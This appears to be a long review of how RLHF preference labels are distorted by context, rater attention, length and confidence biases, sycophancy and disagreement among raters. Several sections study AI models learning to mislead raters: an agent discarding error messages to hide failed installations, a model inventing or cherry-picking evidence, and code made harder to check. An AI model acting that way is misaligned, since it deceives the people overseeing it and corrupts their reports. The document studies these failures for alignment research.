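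Comparing samples side by side can also lead a rater to give weight to irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models compare answers from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations. Another model then rewrote each losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, with instructions not to change its facts or mistakes. The raters switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When they scored each answer separately, the rewriting reversed the order in only 9% of cases.

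A second test used instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. Each pair contained two answers that followed every instruction and differed only in style. The raters were told to judge only whether the answers followed the instructions, so the correct result was a tie. When the raters scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When they compared the two answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although that option was available.

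Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which the assertive answer broke some of the instructions. Comparisons became much less accurate when the worse answer was assertive, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores given to each answer separately stayed about as accurate as before.

This resembles Hsee's result, except that here the comparison highlights a difference that shouldn't count. Designers shouldn't necessarily go back to scores, though, because a seven-point scale on which most answers get the same number is hard to bias but will also miss small improvements. Some rewrites may also have made an answer clearer, in which case the raters had good reason to switch to it. The raters were models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

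The same paper includes a direct test of whether a third answer affects how the other two are ranked. Two versions of Llama 3 ranked answers A and B together with a third answer, either C or D. The table shows how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

| AI rater | Third answer shown last | Third answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

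C and D were ordinary answers, not designed as decoys, and a small change in the prompt could change a close judgment in either direction. The test therefore shows that these raters' judgment of a pair depends on the rest of the set, but it doesn't show a consistent shift towards one kind of answer. Reversals were more common when the third answer came first, perhaps because raters then judged the other two against it. Hasan and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their human participants, who chose the target most often when the decoy came first.

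Some developers have an AI rater compare every answer with the same fixed answer from another model, which makes the results easier to compare. The choice of reference answer can still affect which features stand out. For instance, differences in length may stand out more beside a terse reference answer than beside a long one.

### Is there a settled preference to report?

Context effects would be easier to correct if raters had stable preferences that the context only disturbed. Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices with a method called choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had chosen, alone on a new page, and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as their choice.

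Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

The figure depends on what counts as detection. AI raters coded the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly objected that this was not the answer they chose, so some people may have noticed and said nothing. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the manipulation afterwards. Other justifications matched the answer the person originally chose, which suggests that people remembered at least something about their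 choice.

The experiment also changed what people saw after they had chosen. An ordinary pipeline would have saved the original choice, which may have been sound. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but the human experiment doesn't estimate how many labels in real datasets are wrong. It is better evidence about raters' explanations, because if a rater can defend either answer equally easily, their defense of the recorded one is little reassurance that it is right.

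In a similar test, the experimenter calmly and falsely told fifteen AI models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt. When the prompt included only their choice, without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still detected nearly every false claim. Most models gave in to social pressure, with the median model doing so 91% of the time when the experimenter called the other answer much better and asked for a second look.

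In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels do not express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people give answers, called non-attitudes, to questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 20% of 683 pairs of very similar items, the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

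The problem also affects questions with serious consequences. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

People who rated more consistently also gave higher harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also not known whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

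These are ratings on a scale, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two concrete answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF judgments probably rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about judgments of political neutrality, emotional support or harm.

Variable choices can also reflect a real but weak preference. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a margin of ln 3 fairly describes that rater. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading, but object that the same 75% could come from people with no preference, or from something the model should not learn, such as wording or screen position.

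People who choose at random do limited damage because they only pull the reward margin towards zero, which may be right if nobody cares about the difference. A systematic influence is worse because more data makes the reward model more confident in it. Even when a preference is real, how often a rater picks A over B depends on which contexts the designer happened to use. Suppose the rater picks A 90% of the time in one kind of sample set and 60% in another. An equal mix gives 75%, but a three-to-one mix favoring the first kind gives 82.5%, which raises the margin from 1.10 to 1.55.

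### Models that let the set change the score

A choice model can represent context effects by adding a term to each sample's score:

P(x chosen from S) = exp(r(x) + c(x, S)) / [sum of exp(r(y) + c(y, S)) over every sample y in S]

Here r(x) is the part of the score that depends only on the sample, and c(x, S) is the amount the set S adds or subtracts. If c is always zero, this is the ordinary softmax model. If c can take any value in any set, the model can fit every pattern of choices, so it predicts nothing about a new set. A useful model therefore needs a theory of how the set changes the score.

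Psychologists usually start from comparisons between pairs of options. In the tally that Rath and colleagues use, the evidence for option x is

sum over every other option y of n(x, y) × V(x, y)

where V(x, y) is 1 if x beats y and 0 otherwise, and n(x, y) is the weight that the person gives to that comparison. In the example about side effects, A beats C, while the contests between A and B and between B and C are too close to call. A therefore scores n(A, C) and B scores zero. One of the leading models, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, gives more weight to comparisons between similar options, as Hasan and colleagues explain. A and C are alike, so A's easy win counts for a lot.

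These models take attributes such as price and quality as their input. For a chatbot answer, someone would have to choose and measure the attributes, or a neural network would have to learn them from choices made in many different sets of answers. According to the meta-analysis, leading models also make very different predictions once the options no longer follow the usual arrangement. In their original form, the models don't account for layout or order on the screen.

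Even a model that predicted every choice would not determine the intended reward, because adding any amount to r(x) and subtracting it from c(x, S) in every set leaves the predictions unchanged. The designer has to choose a context in which c counts as zero, and that choice can change which sample has the higher reward. In the earlier example, A's margin over B is −0.16 when raters see only those two, 0.20 when C is also present, and 0.02 when the two contexts are averaged. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not show which one reflects the intended reward.

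A pair is also a context, even if it is convenient to treat it as neutral. If the aim is to satisfy users who see one answer at a time, separate judgments may be a better guide. If the aim is an informed judgment, a larger set may be better than either, because one answer can show the rater what another left out. For example, if B fails to mention a dangerous interaction with another medicine and the rater learns of it only by reading C, the rater should think less of B. A model that removed this change as a bias would lose what the rater learned from C.

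The options a rater considers may differ from the samples on the screen. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call it choice set misspecification when a learning system is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. They found that some of these errors make no difference on average, while others make the learned reward much worse or, in some cases, better.

Suppose a rater can accept an answer or ask for another, and compares it with a good answer seen an hour ago, which has a score of u. Under the softmax rule, the odds of accepting a sample with score r are exp(r − u). A designer who assumes that the remembered answer has a score of zero will underestimate the sample's score by u. The error cancels when comparing two samples if the rater holds both to the same standard. But if raters expect more as the policy improves, a later sample will get a lower estimated score than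 an equally good earlier one.

Forcing raters to choose between two samples avoids that error if independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds, meaning that other answers don't affect which of the two a rater prefers. If other answers do affect the choice, one that the rater remembers can act as a decoy, making one of the two samples look better by comparison, and the dataset will contain no record of this.

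## What happens when the rater misses what matters in a sample?

Sometimes the rater can't see the fact that decides which sample is better, as when a coding agent changes files that the rater never opens. At other times the fact is visible but the rater overlooks it, such as a wrong dose in the middle of a long, fluent answer. In both cases the label reflects how the samples looked to the rater, so training rewards looking good. More time and care can help raters catch the wrong dose, but not the changes in files they never open.

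### When the rater cannot see what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that raters know they are missing something and fill the gap with beliefs. The apparent value of what a rater observes is

sum over possible histories of [rater's probability that the history happened, given the observation × its true value]

The rater then chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, using apparent values instead of true ones. Standard reward learning assumes the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data it recovers each sample's apparent value, and the policy learns to maximize that value.

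In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success brings the total to 11, and a failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages. A failure concealed in this way is worth −5, because the rater dislikes concealment, but the log shows only the driver's success, exactly as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

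Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) or concealed a failure (worth −5). The rater then values the short log at the average, −2. A logged failure is worth −4, so the rater chooses a concealed failure over a logged one 88% of the time. A rater who could see everything would choose the logged failure 73% of the time.

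The table gives each policy's average value in this case and in a second case, where the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
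| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training favours discarding errors, although logging them is better. This happens even though the rater is far from gullible. The incentive would disappear only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a short log hides a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a sample's overestimation error as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value falls short of the true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best policy. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything. In the first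 case, the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5.

The second case shows the other failure, overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious rater would mistake the short log for a cover-up. Training therefore favours a further installation that will probably fail, because its log will be complete. A policy shows overjustification if its underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

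They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, provided the best policy does not also maximise apparent value. A policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between them grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The result also covers direct preference optimization.

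The gap between apparent and true value would average zero if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. But training keeps changing the policy, so whatever a rater had learned about how often the agent conceals failures would soon be out of date.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Designers who knew the rater's beliefs could use them when fitting the reward. They would look for true values that, averaged under those beliefs, explain the rater's choices, rather than assign the apparent value to whatever happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small installation tasks, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary reward learning led to a suboptimal policy in all four, while the method that used the beliefs found the best policy in three.

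It failed in the first case in the table, where the rater's choices leave the reward ambiguous. When CUDA installs successfully, there are no errors to discard, so the log looks the same whether or not the agent used the option. Suppose the rater thinks both are equally likely. The true total is 11 either way, but a reward that gave 21 to a success with the option and 1 to a success without it would also average 11, so it would predict the same choices. Under that reward, discarding errors is worth 8 on average and logging them is worth −1.5. The policy would learn to conceal failures even though the designers had modelled the rater perfectly.

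In general, a change in the reward doesn't affect the rater's choices if it averages to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every possible observation. Potential shaping doesn't affect the choices either, but it leaves the best policy the same, whereas this kind of change may not. How much ambiguity remains depends on the task. In a second example, where the log shows failures but not successes, the choices determine the value of every complete run up to a constant. Some ambiguity remained in one of the three successful tests, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

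Lang and colleagues also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the reward. Finding out what raters believe is probably harder. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter, such as whether the installation worked, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) pursues the same idea. Another option is to pay raters to inspect some samples in full. In the example above, a rater who saw the commands as well as the log could tell the two kinds of success apart.

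### When the rater could notice but does not

Showing the rater everything creates a different problem, since few people will read thousands of lines of commands with equal care. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing models a rater with limited attention as follows:

log odds of choosing A over B = d + a × (true value of A − true value of B)

True value here means the value the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. The attention a, which is never negative, measures how strongly the difference in true value affects the choice. The default d covers anything that favours one sample regardless of its true value, such as its position, a familiar format or a confident tone. With a = 1 and d = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Both a and d can differ from pair to pair.

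The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out more. The harder a difference is to check, the less it affects the choice. The theory yields the formula exactly only under special conditions, so Xing uses it as a simplification.

A nearly even split between two samples can mean that they are about equally good or that raters mostly missed an important difference. Two summaries that differ by a comma might have a true gap of 0.1 and an attention of 1. Two contracts, one with a ruinous clause on page nine, might have a true gap of 5 and an attention of 0.02. Multiplying the gap by the attention gives log odds of 0.1 in both cases, so the better sample wins 52.5% of the time and the reward model learns the same small margin for the clause as for the comma.

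This complicates the advice of Sun and colleagues to compare answers fairly close in quality. If raters' attention is near zero, votes split almost evenly, as they do when answers are close, but each label is little better than a random guess. A designer who looks for close votes may therefore collect pairs that nobody has judged properly.

### How correct majorities give the wrong order

Low attention does limited harm if it is equally low for every pair, because all the margins shrink by the same factor and the samples keep their order. When attention varies between pairs, the order can change even if there are no defaults and most raters choose correctly in every pair.

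Xing's example has three samples, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. The log odds for the better sample depend on a small number ε.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds for the better sample | Its win rate if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

B and C could be two versions of the same program that differ in one line, which makes the faulty line easy to spot. A might be the best program but have a completely different design, so it is hard to compare with B or C.

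If all three pairs appear equally often and ε is small, each sample's fitted score is its average log odds against all three samples, counting the comparison with itself as zero. For A this is (ε + ε) ÷ 3, or 2ε/3. For B it is (−ε + 5ε) ÷ 3, or 4ε/3, and for C it is −2ε. Shifting the scores so that C has zero gives 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. B scores higher than A because its easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

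The same thing happens at ε = 0.4, where the scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The reward model then predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, but A beats B 60% of the time. The arithmetic resembles the earlier example, in which option R overtook B by beating G so often. The win rates in that example could reflect what people really wanted, whereas in this one everyone would rank A first after a careful look.

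### Why more labels may not help

A more flexible reward model would not solve this. Take any observed win rates, any set of true values and any levels of attention. Setting each pair's default to

d = observed log odds − a × (difference in true value)

reproduces the win rates exactly. Without further assumptions, the labels are therefore compatible with every possible ranking. A prior belief about the reward could favour one ranking over another, but the labels could not show whether that belief was right.

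If designers can rule out defaults, the majority in each pair shows which sample is better, but its size doesn't show by how much. The votes in the example fit true values of 2, 1 and 0, but they fit 100, 1 and 0 equally well if raters paid much less attention to pairs that include A.

Even finding the better sample can take a great many labels. Suppose there are no defaults, the attention is known, and the designer wants the chance of picking the wrong sample to be at most α. Xing proves that the number of independent labels must be at least

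4 × (1 − 2α)² ÷ (a² × gap²)

Halving the rater's attention quadruples the minimum number of labels, and at zero attention no number is enough. For a true gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 324 labels at an attention of 0.1 and 32,400 at 0.01.

Xing's bounds imply that effort is better spent on helping raters see the difference between samples than on collecting more votes from raters who can't. Response times might help identify the pairs where raters need this help because, unlike a single label, they carry information about the size of the gap between two samples.

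### Length and confidence

Some rater defaults can't be detected from how well the reward model fits the comparisons. If raters give a fixed bonus to every sample with some visible feature, such as a familiar format, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly by adding the bonus to the score. The policy then learns to produce that feature.

Length is the best-known example, and the bias in the data can look negligible. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). If a longer style of answer won 52.5% of comparisons, its reward margin would be only 0.1. With a drift penalty of strength 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the best policy would multiply the odds of using that style by about 148.

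Rubrics don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. Using school mathematics problems, the researchers paired an incorrect solution first with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct one that was almost three times as long. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct solution equally often in both tests. The oldest model did no better than chance at the normal length but usually chose the padded correct solution. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short incorrect solution to a long correct one.

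The developers of those newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Correcting one bias can also strengthen others. Length and a confident tone may each correlate with quality in the training data, so if designers penalise length, the policy can still gain reward by sounding confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this effect.

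Fein and colleagues also tested how hedging affects reward models by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. Training on such a reward would teach a policy to sound certain when it is wrong, and raters and users would lose a warning they could have acted on.

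Fein and colleagues substantially reduced both biases with a simple repair. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, or long answers from short ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1% after the repair for hedging and fell to 69.3% after the repair for length.

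Some of the bias that these tests measure in reward models may come not from human raters but from the language model that a developer turned into the reward model, or from AI-written training data. AI raters have similar weaknesses. Tripathi and colleagues found that a more assertive style changed these raters' verdicts.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is wrong. A rater might reward it because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the mistake. In Xing's terms, the rater favours agreement by default, and this default competes with the difference in accuracy. Suppose the answer that corrects the user is better by 2 points, but the default towards agreement is 0.5. At an attention of 0.1, the log odds favour the agreeing answer by 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, so it wins 57% of the time. If attention rises to 0.5, it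 wins only 38% of the time.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction from the activations did not work here, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when raters' votes produce a reward that favors agreeing with a user's false belief. The result depends only on pairs in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. It uses the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs that the starting policy would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

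The average log odds that the agreeing answer wins can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is exceptionally clear. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

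With light training, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the sign of the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise sycophancy even when correcting answers earn more reward on average. If the starting policy almost never endorses the false belief, training has almost nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to answers the policy had written without instructions to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy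 rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that reward models can increase sycophancy, though it doesn't show where the bias came from. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. Arena collects its votes this way. Shapira and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could by giving the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to other raters.

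They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was at the start. Of all policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The method needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. That is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only by what it leaves out, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

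### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

If raters miss errors, training might produce errors that are easier to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened under ordinary training that wasn't meant to cause it. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

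The researchers trained the story model once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

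| Task and reward | Change in how often raters approved | Raters' error rate before and after | Change in how often they accepted wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

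The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programs had become harder to read while still passing the raters' tests. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be due to a change in the number of wrong answers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study's code and found that training on the story task cut each story so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, with none of the story. Because the policy usually had too little text to work out the right answer and the reward models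 had none to check it against, training could reward little except a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they removed the story text again but kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original setup, by contrast, it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the change of model or the added reasoning also played a part.

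The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or the one with the task-specific reward model.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real raters often can't check a long source. This is true of some rating work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF and did not mention that the reward models lacked the story. The study is better evidence for what Lang and colleagues predict when the reward cannot depend on the relevant facts than for what ordinary RLHF does when the reward can depend on them.

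The human results still show that people accepted more of the wrong answers after this training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study, and they agree that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their policy answered far more questions correctly, but its remaining errors could have become harder to spot.

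## What does the reward mean when raters disagree or preferences run in cycles?

Suppose 60% of raters rank three samples in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody overlooks anything, and everyone answers according to their own ranking. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but the reward model gives B the highest score.

| Sample | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score, with C at zero |
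|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

When all pairs appear equally often, the fitted model ranks options by their average win rates, as in the earlier example with options B, R and G. Here it ranks B above A because everyone prefers B to C. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A wins 60% of those comparisons.

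### The reward model as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they applied or a passing mood. The two types of rater in Xu and colleagues' work on vote splitting are a simple case.

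They proved that with hidden context, unlimited data and equally sampled pairs, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives candidates points according to their rank. With two points for first place and one for second, the 100 raters in the example give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40.

The learned reward is then like an election result, and it may not describe what any individual wants. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to rank B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

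### Is Borda or majority rule better for people?

That depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't show. In both cases below, each person gives each sample a value between 0 and 1, and these values fit the rankings in the example.

| Case | Values for the 60% (A, B, C) | Values for the 40% (A, B, C) | Average values (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60, 0.94, 0.20 |
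| 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.46, 0.36 |

In the first case, B is a good compromise, and majority rule would choose a sample that 40% of people find worthless. In the second, A is nearly as good as anything else for the minority and far better for the majority, so the Borda count chooses the wrong sample, even though the majority prefers the sample with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

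Both rules can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and minus half a point to everyone else. Including it would gain 1.6 points per user on average, but users would vote against it by four to one.

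The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer one sample to another, because it uses only each sample's position in each rater's ranking. A strong preference counts for more than a weak one only if the rater ranks other samples between the two being compared. This can be an advantage, because maximising average value would give extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

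When raters disagree, the fitted scores still usually rank samples by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every sample. The ranking is more likely to differ from that order when some samples divide people much more than others.

### Giving each sample a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each sample a distribution of scores. One version outputs a mean and a spread, then predicts choices with the same bell-curve formula that Fang and colleagues use. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. A sample that pleases some raters and appals others should get a wide distribution.

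They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The combined data given to the reward model did not indicate which criterion applied. They evaluated the reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

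| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution by itself led to a higher jailbreak rate than learning a single score. The improvement came from judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a pessimistic estimate. A jailbroken answer is helpful but harmful, so its distribution has a long lower tail.

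The distributions also showed that the dataset mixed two criteria. In the version with score levels, the samples themselves accounted for 63% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 53% on the harmlessness data, but only 41% on the combined data. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning without knowing the hidden context.

Pessimism suits this test because the answers that divided raters were often dangerous. It would also penalise an answer that divides people for harmless reasons, such as a joke that only some find funny.

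### How much value can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible harm to a population with mixed preferences. In their model, each person values every sample between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(k × [value of x − value of y])

where k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At k = 5, someone who values one sample at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a training method is its worst result over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons:

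distortion = largest possible value of [best average value any permitted policy could achieve ÷ average value of the trained policy]

A policy is permitted if it stays within a set distance of the starting model. A distortion of 2 means the method might deliver only half of the available value.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | At least about k, at most about k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
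| Nash methods | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |

These approximations hold for large k. Nash methods train a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, and no method can offer a better guarantee when each person supplies one comparison. The exact factor is (k/2) × (1 + e^−k) ÷ (1 − e^−k), which is about 2.5 at k = 5.

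The S-shaped curve that turns values into choices makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose the curve's steepness is k = 5, and 20% of people value sample A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A, while the majority picks the alternative 62% of the time. The minority's difference in value is ten times as large, but it shifts a person's choice probability by only about four times as much. Since the majority has four times as many people, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All the other samples also tie with one another, so a training method cannot identify A from the win rates, even though A is worth 0.20 on average and each alternative only 0.08.

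RLHF has another problem when the compared samples are unlike those the policy can produce. Suppose raters compare A and B almost only with a third sample, C, which the starting model hardly ever writes. People's values, again with k = 5, are as follows.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C easily beats both A and B, but B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%, so the fitted reward puts B slightly above A. A limit on drift prevents the policy from producing C often, which leaves mostly A and B. With enough freedom to move between those two, the policy almost always produces B rather than A, even though B has an average value of 0.03, against 0.19 for A, and A would win 71% of direct comparisons with B.

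The exponential bound depends on this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared samples come from the starting policy itself, which is closer to how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers have more reason to worry. Distortion is calculated for the worst-case population, so it doesn't estimate how much value chatbots lose in practice.

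### Does RLHF respect majorities after all?

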